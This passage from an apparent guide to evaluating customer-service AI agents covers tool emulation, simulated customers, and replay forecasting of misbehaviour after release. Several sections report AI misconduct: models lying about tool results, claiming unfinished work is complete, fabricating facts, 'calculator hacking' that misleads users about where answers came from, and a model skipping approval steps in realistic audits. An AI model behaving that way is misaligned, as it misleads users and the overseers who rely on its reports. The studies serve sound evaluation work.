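Recorded replies contain the odd formats and temporary outages of the real service, which testers rarely think to invent. But Williams, Sheahan and colleagues observe in the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a recording is less useful once a new model takes a substantially different path from the old one. If the old agent searched by order number and the new one searches by email address, the testers have no reply to play back.

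### How accurately language models emulate tools

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested emulation directly. The researchers recorded an agent's tool calls in 191 small software environments and kept 400 calls, from 167 of those environments, as test cases. For each case, a model received the complete state before the call, the call and the tool's code. It had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored records. The researchers compared both predictions with what the code had done.

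All seven models were almost perfect when a call changed nothing. When a call changed the records, the models predicted the complete new state in only 10 to 23 percent of cases. With a single change, they were right 36 to 72 percent of the time, and with five changes no model exceeded 4 percent. Liu and colleagues call this the "state-change cliff". Accuracy recovered somewhat at seven changes, mainly because several of those calls repeated one simple change, such as blocking consecutive dates. Letting the models reason first raised the best overall score only from 42.3 to 43.5 percent.

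Scoring was strict enough that one model failed after predicting all five changes from a login check because its time was 34 seconds off. Times and other values that exist only once the code runs appeared in about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, so they cannot explain most of those failures. A more common mistake was leaving out side records. Among the failures where the call should have added something new, such as a log entry, the models omitted it 68 to 79 percent of the time. Models also invented rules. Four of them rejected three valid wildlife sightings, and three of the four gave an invalid latitude as the reason, although the latitudes were ordinary ones such as 38.75.

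An agent would not be able to see many of these errors. For four of the models, the reply was exactly right in 50 to 64 percent of the failures that involved three or more changes. A refund is this kind of call, since it adds a refund record, changes the order's refunded total and writes to the payment log. Suppose an emulated refund tool reports success but adds no record. The agent truthfully passes the message on, the grader finds an empty refunds table, and the trial looks like the kettle trial in which the agent made a false claim. Only the tool's reply in the trace shows that the sandbox caused the failure.

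Real use would probably be harder than the benchmark, because Liu and colleagues supplied the correct state for every call, while an emulator in a long conversation often has to work it out from earlier messages, including its own mistakes. A small model they trained for the job beat the larger ones but still got only 45.3 percent of the states right. It is sounder to keep the records in an ordinary database and let a language model write only the free text, such as a courier's note about a damaged parcel.

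OccuBench uses a language model to simulate workplace scenarios because many of them, including emergency triage and customs processing, have no public test system. Its 382 tasks cover 100 scenarios. Each simulated workplace consists of a prompt with its rules, a list of tools, a starting state, and notes on what each field means, for example that the number of free rooms falls after a booking. The model has no database and tracks changes only through the conversation.

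Hu and colleagues then changed the model that simulated the workplace, while keeping the tasks and eight agents the same. The agents averaged 67.9 percent with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, 63.4 percent with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3 percent with GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents. In one task, an agent tried to authorise the return of an order delivered in November 2023. The GPT-5.2 simulator treated the current year as 2026 and refused because the 30-day window had passed, but the task did not include that check. The comparison somewhat favours Gemini 3 Flash, because the researchers had used it to create the tasks and confirm that agents could solve them.

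The ranking of agents was steadier than their scores. In 24 of 28 pairs, the same agent came out ahead with both the Gemini and Qwen simulators. An emulated workplace can therefore help a shop choose between two agents early on, if the shop first checks the emulator, but the pass rate does not predict how many refunds an agent will handle correctly. Hu and colleagues recommend adding tests in a real environment when amounts must be correct to the cent.

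### When a simulated run passes as real

Williams and colleagues tried to improve emulation by giving the emulator more information. They used about 120,000 traces of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent, all from traffic for which they had the complete state of the code. They cut off each conversation at a certain point and had a newer model, GPT-5.5, continue it while GPT-5.4 produced the tool replies. They could not use live systems because an unreleased model might leak data or damage something during the test.

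The emulator had four aids:

- The original trace, so that an identical call could get an identical reply.
- The codebase as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the emulator could run commands and return the actual results.
- A searchable database of calls and replies from other conversations, which showed what each tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, from which the emulator could find out what a call would probably have returned.

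A separate judge, based on GPT-5.4, then received the shared opening and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6 percent of comparisons without the aids and in 49.5 percent with all four. A judge that could not tell the two apart would make this mistake 50 percent of the time, and a higher figure would mean that the simulations seemed more realistic to it than the real continuations.

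One judge could not tell the difference, but a better judge might. The researchers tried to make the test hard by alternately improving the emulator's and the judge's prompts over eight rounds. More importantly, a realistic reply can still be wrong, as the fake writes in EnvSimBench show. The codebase gives some protection against such errors, because many of the replies came from running real commands on real files. For the shop, the equivalent would be a copy of last month's order database and a collection of past replies from the payment service.

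Emulators without such material do much worse. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues studied Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario, including the tool replies, to probe another model for misconduct. They showed the model under test a complete Petri transcript and one from actual use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the Petri transcript in 10 percent of pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1 percent. Repeatedly revising each simulated step raised these figures to 26, 7 and 6 percent. In coding tasks, running the model inside real agent software such as Claude Code raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9 to 21 percent, but for Opus 4.8 only from 2 to 3 percent.

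These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because the judges saw whole transcripts with invented users and stories. Still, real files and past replies seem to help more than asking a model to be more convincing. Realism also affected what the tests found. In the more realistic audits, Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it had not done and skipped approval steps during long tasks.

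### What lies behind the tools

A test that replaces the tools checks what the agent does with their replies, but not the systems that normally produce them. The mocked payment service may accept a second refund that the real one would block, or block one that the real one would pay. If two conversations try to refund the same order at the same moment, whether the customer gets $38 or $76 depends on the live database. A sandbox that runs one conversation at a time cannot show which would happen.

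A mocked tool also differs from the real service in speed, usually answering in milliseconds. If the real service takes ten seconds when it is busy, customers may send another message or leave, and the agent may reach its own time limit halfway through a refund. Testers can inject delays to see how the agent reacts to a slow reply, but they have to guess how long and how frequent the real delays will be.

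Resetting after every trial also hides problems that build up. The agent's notes may become outdated, unfinished tickets may accumulate, and a customer may make a fifth claim in a month. Long runs can go wrong in ways that short ones do not. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI paused access to a long-running model. The shop can run some trials in sequence without a reset, so that a simulated week of claims passes through the same database.

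Finally, a real refund sets off other events. The customer gets an email, the accounts change, the warehouse expects a kettle back, and a fraud check may freeze the order. If the mocked tool only adds a row to the refunds table, the test can't show whether the agent's refund carries the reason code that the accounting system requires. When Williams and colleagues forecast misconduct from replayed conversations, most of their largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one. The shop should therefore run a few tasks through its full staging environment, using the payment provider's own test mode instead of the mocked service, and follow each refund through to the email and the accounts.

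## Testing with synthetic users and data

With the order database and the mocked tools in place, the shop still needs customers to talk to the agent. The quickest way to get them is to invent the people, their complaints, and the records the complaints refer to.

### Making a synthetic test

The testers first list the use cases, meaning the kinds of request the agent should handle, and decide how many conversations to spend on each. The shop might choose damaged goods, late parcels, customers who have changed their minds, and claims above $100. For each conversation, a tester or a language model writes a **persona**, a short description of an invented customer. The user simulator, the language model that plays the customer, follows this description throughout. For the kettle task it could look like this:

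| Part of the persona | Kettle task |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get $38 back for a cracked kettle |
| Knows | Name, email address, and that the kettle came last week |
| Does not know | The order number |
| Style | Short messages, slightly irritated |
| Stops when | The agent confirms the refund, refuses it twice, or hands over to staff |

The line about what the customer does not know is easy to forget. Without it, the simulator may make up an order number when the agent asks for one, and the agent then searches for an order that does not exist. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes the simulator briefs used in the τ-bench family, which separate known from unknown information and include an instruction to wait for the agent's questions before giving details.

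A synthetic user's records have to match the persona. It is safer to generate the records first and write the persona from them, because a program can then copy the facts across. If a language model writes the two separately, they will sometimes contain conflicting facts.

Snowglobe, a commercial simulator made by Guardrails AI, automates most of this work. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) explains that Snowglobe needs only a description of the agent and the definitions of its tools. A group of language models uses these to work out the use cases, the likely customers, and the situations that would call for each tool. Testers can also supply past conversations, from which Snowglobe extracts common requests and ways of writing. Instead of keeping a database, Snowglobe gives each persona a partial set of records and a plan for how they should change. The model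 playing that persona also answers the agent's tool calls, so fake writes are a risk here too.

### What invented customers offer, and what they lack

A shop about to sell a new kind of product has no past conversations about it, so it may have to use invented ones. Invented conversations also keep customers' details away from the companies that supply the models, although they do this less well if testers give the generator real conversations to imitate. Testers can change one fact in an invented conversation and keep everything else the same. They can also run 500 claims above $100 in an afternoon, whereas the shop might receive only a few a week.

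Simulated customers are also fast and cheap to run. Alcobaça and colleagues generated 100 conversations in under ten minutes on average. Jain and Sandhu paid about 1.75 cents per conversation for a simulator based on the open model Gemma-31B, or less than $18 for 1,000 customers, not counting the agent.

Invented records, however, are usually too tidy. A program that generates orders gives each one a single price and a single delivery date, because its programmer thought only of those fields. Real orders can arrive in two parcels on different days, be discounted by a voucher after the sale, or be paid for half by gift card and half by credit card. It is then unclear when the 30-day limit starts or what "no more than the price" means. Testers can add these complications on purpose, but only the kinds they already know about.

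Testers also invent the mix of requests. If they decide that a tenth of the conversations will be about late parcels, the overall pass rate depends on that decision as much as on the agent.

### How simulated customers differ from people

The most thorough comparison of simulated and human customers is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in March 2026. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Three separate groups each covered every task, which produced 495 conversations. Each participant read a task instruction, talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey about how it had gone. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

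They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on what they call the User-Sim Index. It averages six scores: communication style, the way customers share information, the way they clarify things, their reactions to errors, how closely the agent's success rate matches its rate with people, and how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. For a single behaviour the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

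where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people in 15.3 percent, for example, so GPT-4o scores about 48 on politeness. The best simulator overall, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group with another.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. All three models are now old, but the shop still can't assume that the newest model will make the best customer.

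| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The table shows differences in style, clarification and reactions to errors. Human and simulated customers also share information differently. In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the whole conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

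Simulators express either too much uncertainty or too little. GPT-4o sounded unsure even when its instructions were clear, while UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, expressed certainty in 10.6 percent of its messages, compared with 1.0 percent for people.

When something went wrong, people tended to complain, while simulators changed their approach. In an airline task where bookings were mixed up, the person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. The researchers measured these reactions by matching words across whole conversations, so the last row of the table does not prove that an agent's mistake caused each change of approach.

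Telling the simulator to behave more like a person can correct one habit but make others worse. On 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent on those tasks. But uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small, and a better prompt may exist.

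### Success rates and customers' own verdicts

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable one. The Carnegie Mellon researchers call this an "easy mode" because simulated customers are patient, cooperative and well informed, and rarely cause the difficulties that real customers do.

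The reward from τ-bench's automatic grader was only weakly related to the participants' own verdicts. Of the conversations that the grader failed, participants considered 70.6 percent successful. Of those it passed, they considered 33 percent unsuccessful or only partly successful. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same whether the grader had passed or failed the conversation.

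The sensible reading is that the shop needs both its code grader and customers' opinions, because they measure different things. The participants could not compare the final database with the intended one, and the customer in the kettle trial left satisfied with a refund that did not exist. Some disagreements occur because the agent correctly refuses a request, so it passes the grader but the customer feels they didn't get what they asked for. Others come from known faults in τ-bench's tasks.

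A simulator cannot supply people's opinions of an agent. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as people, it rated the agent as far more human-like and gave much higher scores for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly less likely to judge the task successful.

### Which customers a simulator represents

In January 2026, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues published *Lost in Simulation*, a related study with a more varied group of people. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer in τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shop that changed both its agent and its simulator could therefore mistake a gain of about nine points from the new simulator for an improvement in the agent.

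For the comparison with people, they chose 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the share of five simulated runs that the agent had passed. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To measure how far simulated results were from human ones, Seshadri and colleagues calculated

error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The error for American participants was 15.1 percentage points.

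The simulated runs underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed every simulated run, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of the Americans. On tasks it had passed in 60 percent of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0 percent of them.

The simulator's error also varied by group. It was 11.7 points for white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of the first group and 39.4 percent of the second. This difference in success remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 percent against 33.4 percent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between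 the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

These rates included different kinds of mistake. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent took the right action with wrong details in 39.0 percent of conversations, compared with 25.2 percent for speakers of Standard American English and 32.2 percent for simulated customers. For the refund agent, that could mean refunding the right customer for the wrong item. The shop could not tell from a simulator's single average that some of its customers face this error more often than others.

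The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers to decide who was at fault. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent for 48.9 percent of the failures and the customer for 40.0 percent. With human customers, the figures were 24.5 percent and 62.2 percent. People misread the instructions, left things out, or did only part of what the task required. The shop still has to serve such customers, so a test that rarely includes them misses a large source of failure.

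Giving the simulator a nationality did not reliably bring its results closer to those of real participants from that country. An Indian name and city brought them 7.9 points closer, but a Kenyan name and city moved them 8.6 points further away.

### Whether simulators flatter the agent

Both studies found that simulators inflate success on average, though Seshadri and colleagues also found that they understate it, only on the hardest tasks. Across the 18 tasks they chose, the agent succeeded with 50.0 percent of simulated customers and 45.2 percent of Americans. Part of the understatement would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using the same five simulated runs that they then compared with people. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 30 percent, it has about a one-in-six chance of failing all five runs. The task then lands in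 the hardest group, where the agent's result with people will look surprisingly good.

The simulator's competence also affects the results. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues report that an agent succeeded on τ-bench with 82.4 to 84.4 percent of customers played by three leading models, compared with 63.6 percent of those played by people. With two small models that had no special training, the success rate was about 15 points below the human figure. Models that various teams had trained to imitate users came within 10.3 points of it. The comparison may be flawed, because Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but their human figure is identical to the one the Carnegie Mellon researchers measured with GPT-5.2. A stronger agent may therefore explain part of the higher success rate with the leading models.

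These results suggest that capable models make the agent's work easier by following their instructions more carefully than a person would, while weak models make it harder by forgetting their goal or confusing their role. A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, says that models trained on real conversations expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. One such model, UserLM-8B, lowered the agent's success rate in the Carnegie Mellon study, but the researchers attributed this to the model's trouble with complicated instructions.

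Jain and Sandhu tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with seven customer simulators on 375 tasks and checked whether each simulated customer followed its brief. In the retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 58.8 to 88.6 percent depending on the simulator. The agent's pass rate fell by about 52 percentage points on average when a customer abandoned or changed its goal, but hardly changed when a customer gave information too early, which was the most common fault.

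Customers who volunteer their details do not seem to raise the score much, which weakens one explanation for the easy mode. But they do change what the test covers, because the agent no longer has to look up that information. It made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations with these customers. The shop could therefore get an excellent pass rate and still not know whether its agent can find an order when the customer has forgotten the number.

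*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) points out that the people in all these comparisons had been given a goal, so they could not lose interest in it. Chen instead used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. A simulator read part of each conversation and wrote the customer's next message. It matched eventual buyers closely. Customers who did not buy showed resistance in 25.1 percent of their real messages, but in only 13.5 percent of those the simulator wrote for them. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient mostly moved the error to the buyers. People who want $38 back have a stronger reason to stay than people hearing a sales pitch. Even so, some will give up when the agent asks for a third piece of identification, and tests with simulated customers will probably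 underestimate how many.

### Nubank's case for simulation

Alcobaça and colleagues give the best practical answer to these criticisms. Most of them work at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, where they used Snowglobe to develop customer-service agents. They do not expect simulated conversations to reproduce live results. They want to find differences between two versions that are large enough to affect which one goes live. Their method works as follows:

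1. Run the current agent with a fixed simulator setup and keep the conversations as a baseline.
2. Change the agent, predict what the change will improve, and decide in advance what result would justify a live test.
3. Run the changed agent with the same simulator setup.
4. Score both sets of conversations with the same graders.
5. If the result meets the requirement, allow the changed agent into a live A/B test, where some customers get the old version and others the new one. If not, revise the change and compare it with the same baseline again.

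The refund shop might predict that its agent will make fewer false promises if it has to look up each refund before confirming it. The shop could require the rate of false promises after payment errors to halve, with no increase in wrong refunds. It would then run both versions of the agent with the same personas and injected faults.

To check the simulator, the researchers used four versions of an agent that answered questions about card deliveries. For each version, they compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones. A language model graded every conversation on five points, such as whether the agent handled a replacement card properly and whether it was concise. The researchers also built a simple simulator from two prompted models, one for the customer and one for the tools. Each persona in it had only a name, a city, a problem and a tone.

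| Average failure rate | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 40.8% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Snowglobe | 33.1% | 55.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% |
| Simple simulator | 45.3% | 43.2% | 37.9% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly picked the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. The simple simulator, which used two prompted models, had a correlation of −0.09 and ranked the best version last.

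Simulated customers wrote more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. Only 22.4 percent of simulated customers used 50 words or fewer, compared with 89.0 percent of real customers. Seven of the bank's experts read 100 unlabeled transcripts and correctly identified 77 of them as real or simulated.

Nubank then used simulation to develop a broader agent that manages cards. The first version unnecessarily handed customers to staff in 22.4 percent of simulated conversations. The next three versions did so in 28.8 to 34.0 percent, and the fifth did so in 16.0 percent. In a live test against the old delivery agent, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points. The bank's net promoter score, which is the share of customers who would recommend the service minus the share who would advise against it,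 rose by 36.69 points.

Finally, the team screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations to find an open model to replace GPT-5.2 in this agent. It chose Qwen3.5-122B, although in simulation this model failed an information retrieval check 35.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for GPT-5.2. The team improved the prompt to reduce that weakness before going live. In the A/B test, the share of sessions completed without a person rose by another 8.82 points, with no statistically significant change in the net promoter score.

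### How far the Nubank results go

Four versions are very few for a correlation. Snowglobe ordered five of the six pairs correctly, but a simulator that ranked the versions at random would do at least that well one time in six. The correlation is also between a model's grades of simulated conversations and the same model's grades of real ones, so it does not show whether the simulation predicts customer satisfaction.

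Snowglobe's simulated scores for the middle two versions were less than a point apart, with margins of error of about two points each, so it rated them as equal and did not really get them wrong. The sizes of the differences are a bigger problem, since versions 1 and 2 were 2.9 points apart in real use and 22.5 in simulation.

The large rise in the net promoter score came from a comparison with an older agent that covered fewer kinds of request. It shows that the new agent was better, but not how much of the improvement came from simulation. The test of the replacement model is more informative, because the model and its prompt were the main things that changed. But Nubank reports live results only for the configuration it selected, so it is unknown whether one of the others would have done better with real customers.

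Alcobaça and colleagues also report that simulation made development 4.8 times faster. The delivery agent went through ten versions in 212 days (21.2 days each), and the card-management agent went through five in 22 days (4.4 days each). There was no control group, and the second project started from the prompts and tools of the first, with a team that had more experience by then. A "version" also may not mean the same thing in both projects, since at least four of the ten delivery versions went live, while the researchers report only one live comparison between the two agents.

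Two of the 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which sells Snowglobe, and the others were assessing their own employer's product. An independent replication would therefore be useful, particularly of the comparison with the simple simulator. These ties matter less for the live results, which came from thousands of real customers. The researchers also openly report unflattering findings, including the message lengths and the experts' success in spotting simulations.

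### When a simulator can rank versions

A simulator can give inaccurate scores and still rank versions of an agent correctly, because an error that affects every version equally cancels out when testers compare scores. For example, if overly patient simulated customers raise every version's score by ten points, the best version still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong if the simulator raises one version's score more than another's.

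Nubank's figures contain errors of this second kind. Snowglobe understated version 1's failure rate by 7.7 points and overstated version 2's by 11.9 points. When the errors differ this much between versions, a simulated lead of three or four points is weak evidence that one version is better.

How far to trust a simulated comparison of two versions of an agent depends as much on what the developers changed as on the size of the lead. If a shop changes how its agent reacts to an error from the payment service, the customer's style has little effect on the result, so a simulator can compare the two versions fairly. But if the new version stops asking for the order number and waits for the customer to mention it, the worse version would score higher, because simulated customers will supply the number unprompted when many real customers won't.

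Evidence from outside customer service also supports using simulated users to rank agents, within limits. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, used six simulators to rank nine agents that build things such as web apps and games. They compared the results with a ranking based on about 1,000 real sessions per agent. The best simulator put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, which corresponds to an agreement of 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The simulator that behaved most like real users as a group put only 26 pairs in the right order. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, likewise found that the methods with the most lifelike dialogue did not always best reproduce an agent's successes and failures with people.

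The shop can reasonably use a simulator to discard clearly worse versions of the agent and choose which others to try live. If 94 percent of simulated refunds were correct, it should not let its managers expect the same rate with real customers. When two versions score similarly, or when a change affects how the agent talks to people, the shop needs evidence from real people.

### Checking one's own simulator

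Testers can make the first check without real customers, by reading a sample of conversations and judging whether the simulated customer followed its persona. Jain and Sandhu used four to eight yes-or-no questions per task, covering invented facts, information given too early, abandoned goals and information wrongly held back. In 24.4 percent of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken at least one rule, so testers need to inspect successes as well as failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer has its own tools, their model grader wrongly passed 23 of the 54 conversations in which the customer had failed to take a required action. Code should therefore check any customer actions that leave a record.

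Testers can also plant faults in the simulator to check whether their quality measures detect them. Zhou and colleagues created ten such faults, including simulated customers who changed their goal, approved broken work, or favoured one agent. Existing sets of measures detected at most six, and none detected the favouritism. Some gave higher scores to customers who approved broken work. The shop could set its simulator to accept any answer about a refund, and see whether its checks flag the resulting conversations. It can also test the simulator with a bad agent, such as one that never looks up the order. If that agent does not rank last, the simulator should not be used to rank agents.

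If the shop has past conversations, it can compare them with the simulated ones on message length, number of turns, and how often customers give an order number in their first message. Where it lawfully can, it should also make this comparison for separate groups of customers, because the simulation may match customers well on average but poorly for some groups. Asking people to tell real conversations from simulated ones is less useful. In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46 percent of comparisons, which is close to chance, but this set of measures missed four of the ten planted faults.

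A language model can reliably judge which of two simulated conversations is more faithful to a real one only when the difference is large. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), researchers had a model score how faithfully simulations imitated 100 real conversations, then judged pairs of the simulations by hand. The model's scores matched their judgments 80.5 percent of the time when the scores were one point apart and 97.4 percent when they were at least three points apart.

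The most direct check is to have people repeat part of the test. The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The main thing to compare is the agents' ranking in the two tests. The shop could ask 20 employees from outside customer service to play five customers each with the two best versions of its agent. It should let them type as they normally would and tell them they may give up.

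## Testing with real data

A shop that already runs a refund agent can use thousands of real conversations to test a new one. In **replay**, testers give the new agent only the opening of a recorded conversation and let it produce the next step. Rerunning a whole conversation doesn't work because the new agent will ask different questions, which the recorded customer can't answer. Replay avoids most of this problem.

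### How replay works

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI turned replay into a way of forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release. Applied to the shop, their method has five steps:

1. Pick customer messages at random from recent conversations. In one of them, a customer complains about a cracked kettle, the old agent asks for the order number, and the customer types "5127".
2. Keep everything up to that message and delete the rest. The candidate, the version the shop may release, then looks up the order, decides about the refund and writes a reply.
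3. Search the new replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to look for.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misconduct, count how often it occurs, and freeze that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations and compare the rates.

Choosing requests at random in the first step makes a forecast possible. Testers tend to collect difficult cases, and they can't tell from an agent's failure rate on those how often it will fail in ordinary work. A random sample contains easy and hard requests in their usual proportions. Freezing the forecast matters because a team that already knows the real result can adjust its graders, even unintentionally, until the forecast matches it.

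The researchers measure most of their errors as a ratio:

error = max(f / r, r / f)

where f is the forecast rate and r is the rate after release. If the shop forecasts 20 false refund reports per 10,000 replies and later finds 30, the error is 1.5. A forecast of 45 would be wrong by the same factor. Ratios suit rare failures, since a rise from 2 to 20 per 100,000 looks tiny as a difference but means ten times as many affected customers.

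### OpenAI's forecasts

The June 2026 study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the live results, but reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

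They compared replay with two simpler methods. For the first, they used hard prompts, which are real requests that had already made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on such prompts when it releases a model. For the second, they assumed each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the test could not predict a rise or a fall. Excluding extremism narrows replay's lead considerably, to 9 of 10 cases against 7 for the hard prompts.

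A developer also can't know before release which rates will change that much, so a more useful measure is how often replay is right when it forecasts a large change. The published rates for the content categories include 12 forecasts of a change of at least 1.5 times, and 10 of those had the right direction. That is good enough to justify an investigation before release, though the other two would have misled the developer.

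OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the median error as 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times greater. Forecasts and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflected this would correlate well.

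Five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the results were:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

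Replay foresaw that lying about tools would triple. It also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common.

Overall, replay did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the live count would be if the forecast were true:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

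Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of incidents in N live replies. A lower loss is better. Large misses in common categories add the most to the loss, so a few categories decided the result. Replay's disadvantage on fabricated facts was about as large as its advantage on lying about tools, and it would have had the better average if the researchers had excluded only the fabricated facts category.

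Replay was more accurate than last month's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The shop could therefore use last month's rate as its default forecast and treat a large change predicted by replay as a warning, since last month's rate can't signal a change.

The evidence that replay estimates rates better than hard prompts do is weaker than the headline result suggests. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these were not significantly more accurate than those of either simpler method. The team then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The new forecasts were more accurate than the hard prompts in eight of nine categories. After the researchers corrected errors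 in their comparison, this fell to six of nine, which was only just statistically significant. They report all three results and advise against treating the last one as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast in the table concerns **calculator hacking**, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The answer may be correct, but the user is misled about where it came from. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later replayed that model's release, their automated search for new kinds of misconduct found it, so OpenAI could have discovered it in time by using replay. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations during the period, and one success gives little indication of how many others such a search would miss.

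For GPT-5.4, replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Replay also predicted that the rate would fall steeply, but it tripled.

Old conversations could have caused this, if people had begun to ask GPT-5.4 for different things. The replay environment could also have differed from the live one. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live conversations as well as on openings from GPT-5.2's. This splits the error in two:

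old replay / live = (own replay / live) × (old replay / own replay)

The first factor on the right compares GPT-5.4 in replay with GPT-5.4 in use, on the same kinds of conversation, so it measures the mismatch in the environment. The second factor changes only the openings, with the same model and environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5.

The researchers suspect that they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a fault they have since fixed. Behaviour that depends on a particular tool is probably especially sensitive to such differences.

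Before it tests any candidate, the shop can copy this check by replaying its current agent on that agent's own conversations. Suppose the agent falsely reports a refund in 20 of every 10,000 live replies, but in only 5 of every 10,000 replayed ones. The sandbox must then differ from the live system in some way that matters, perhaps because its payment tool never times out.

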